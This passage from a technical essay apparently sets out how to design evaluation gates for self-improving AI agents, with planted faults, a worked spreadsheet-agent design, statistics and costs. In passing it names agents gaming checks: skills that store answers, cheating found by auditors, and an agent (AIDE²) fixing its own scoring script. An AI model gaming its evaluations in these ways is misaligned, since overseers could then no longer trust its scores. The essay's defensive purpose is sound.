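Fresh tasks limit what an optimiser can learn about the gate set, but changing the set carelessly makes scores less reliable. Scores from different splits aren't comparable, as the AIRA2 comparison illustrates. A rotating gate therefore has to run both versions on each fresh batch, as Prompt2Skill does.

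Writing tasks by hand is slow, so designers often generate them. SkillEvolver trains on generated versions of its benchmark tasks, with different data and file names and sometimes a different field. A skill that stores a training file's name will fail validation because that file isn't there. With this setup, SkillEvolver's skills solved 56.8% of 83 tasks, compared with 43.6% for skills written by people and 29.9% with no skill.

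However, the generator did not change the format of the tests or the expected output, so a skill could still depend on either. In general, generated tasks test only the features that the generator changes. A thousand workbooks from one template might add less variety than 20 from different companies. Generation works best for producing new instances of existing task families, which leaves people free to write new families.

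### Planted faults

None of these methods measures how often the gate misses a bad candidate. In mutation testing, software engineers measure this for their own tests by deliberately adding errors to a program and counting how many the tests catch. A gate's designers can do the same with candidates that have known faults. Zhong, Li and colleagues did something similar when they checked that their auditors could recognise the cheating from their pilot study.

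For the spreadsheet agent, one faulty candidate might contain stored answers, another might apply the fixed-value rule even when the user asks for live formulas, and a third might skip its final check. Each fault has to be in a candidate that would otherwise pass, because the gate would reject a candidate that offers no improvement whether or not it detected the fault. An easy solution is to add the fault to the current version and compare this faulty version with an older one that the current version clearly beats. The current version without any fault serves as a control and should pass.

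Suppose the gate rejects 18 of 20 faulty candidates, a catch rate of 90%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%, so 20 faults give only a rough estimate. Designers can also vary how often a fault appears. For an alignment gate, they could train models to flatter users in 5%, 20% or 50% of conversations and find the lowest rate that the gate reliably detects. Finding no sycophancy in a new model is much stronger evidence if the same test would have found it at 5%.

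The scorer needs this treatment as well. Random predictions would have exposed the AIRA2 bug at once, since they too would have received a perfect score.

The catch rate applies only to faults like the planted ones, so the method can prove that a gate is too weak but not that it is strong enough.

### A worked design

This design is for a team that improves the spreadsheet agent and releases a new version every few months. The sizes are illustrative and assume that the agent solves about 60% of its tasks and that 20% of outcomes change between versions.

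| Set | Tasks | Contents | What the optimiser sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 200 | Ten task families | Everything |
| Gate | 240 | 120 new tasks from those families, 120 from six others | Accept or reject, for at most ten candidates |
| Sealed | 400 | 200 tasks from new domains, 200 recent real jobs | Nothing |

A candidate first goes through a leak check. The candidate and the incumbent then attempt all 240 gate tasks in an environment neither can alter, and the candidate must meet three conditions.

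**The candidate must show a clear overall gain** by passing the paired test at the 0.5% level. If 48 outcomes change, at least 34 must be wins. The set is retired at the first promotion, so the chance of promoting a candidate that is no better is at most 5% over ten tests. A candidate with a real ten-point gain has nearly an 80% chance of passing, but one with a five-point gain has only about a one-in-six chance. Detecting five-point gains as reliably would take about four times as many tasks.

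**A candidate must have no net loss on unfamiliar families**, meaning its wins must at least equal its losses on the 120 tasks from the six hidden families. This rule stops about 85% of candidates that are five points worse on those tasks. Without it, a large gain on familiar tasks could offset a loss on unfamiliar ones.

The gate allows at most five **lasting regressions**. When the candidate fails a task that the incumbent passed, both versions attempt it twice more. The task counts as a lasting regression if the incumbent passes both times and the candidate fails both times. If the incumbent reliably solves 144 tasks, a candidate that permanently breaks 10% of tasks like these has more than a 99% chance of exceeding the limit. A candidate that breaks 5% has about a 73% chance.

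The team replaces the gate set after a promotion, after ten rejected candidates, or if it finds a leak. It also does so once the incumbent solves 216 of the 240 tasks, because a ten-point gain would then require solving all 24 remaining tasks. The team moves retired tasks from the familiar families to the development set. The other six families stay hidden, since the optimiser has received only verdicts on them, and each new gate set uses new tasks from them.

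After at most five promotions, the new version and the previous release attempt the sealed set once. This final comparison is necessary because the error budgets of five gate sets could add up to a 25% chance of at least one false promotion. Each 200-task half of the sealed set measures the difference between the two versions to within about six points. If either half shows a statistically significant loss, the team doesn't release the new version and replaces the sealed tasks before trying again. Otherwise, it would be repairing the agent to suit those tasks.

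The team keeps every promoted version. After a release, it reruns the previous version on 100 real jobs a week, and reviewers compare the results without knowing which version produced them. If the outcomes differ on 20 jobs and the new version did worse on at least 16 of them, the team restores the whole previous release, because later edits may depend on a faulty one. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would trigger a rollback about once in three years. A version that was ten points worse would trigger one in about four weeks out of ten. Serious harm should trigger a rollback immediately, whatever the count.

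SkillEvolver cost $3.92 per task for 13 attempts, including the writing of the skill, or about $0.30 per attempt. At that price, the most that one release would need is:

| Part of the design | Agent runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 gate tests on 240 tasks, both versions | 24,000 | $7,200 |
| Reruns of about 14 lost tasks for each of five promotions | 280 | $84 |
| 20 planted faults, a control and an older version | 5,280 | $1,584 |
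| Sealed set, both versions | 800 | $240 |
| Total | 30,360 | $9,108 |

The tasks would cost much more. The first release could need 1,800, including five gate sets. If each takes half an hour to write and check, at $60 an hour, that comes to $54,000. The best way to save money is therefore to write fewer tasks, either by generating new instances or by having the optimiser submit only its most promising candidates.

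### Specialists, secrecy and cost

A gate that uses distant tasks can reject useful specialists. A skill for tax forms needn't help with charts, but under the rule for unfamiliar families, a candidate with no effect on charts would still fail about 42% of the time because of noise. The team could declare in advance which tasks a skill is for and require a gain only on those. On other tasks, it could allow up to six more losses than wins, which would pass about 92% of harmless specialists but also about 58% of candidates that are five points worse on those tasks. To limit the harm from these weaker candidates, the agent should load a skill only for suitable work, and the gate has to test this with tasks that look suitable but aren't.

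Hidden tasks make failures harder to diagnose. The optimiser can still study failures on the development set, and in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, agents that received only verdicts did as well as agents that saw full scores. Diagnosis is harder for the unfamiliar families, because the optimiser has no examples of them and can't tell from a verdict what went wrong. A team can accept slower progress on those families, or reveal a few failed tasks and replace them.

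Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks or noticing that a test favours its designer. AIDE² could repair a broken scoring script only because it had access to information about its own evaluation. Publishing each gate set when it retires would let outsiders check past decisions, and an independent auditor could inspect the current tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Neither is as good as full public scrutiny, but a test that is public while in use can end up in the optimiser's training data.

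Small teams can't afford 1,800 tasks, and many don't need them at first. If a change to the agent alters the outcome on 30% of tasks, a 50-task test has about an 80% chance of confirming a 20-point gain at the 5% significance level, and it costs about $30. Gains that large are most likely early on, while the agent still has obvious faults. Public benchmarks can provide the distant tasks, as they did for AIDE². Its spending caps limited the combined cost of ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 to $875 per agent.

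Fifty tasks are too few to detect small gains. Once the large gains have been made, a small team would do better to have a person read each proposed edit, keep every change easy to undo, and use its tasks mainly to catch serious damage.
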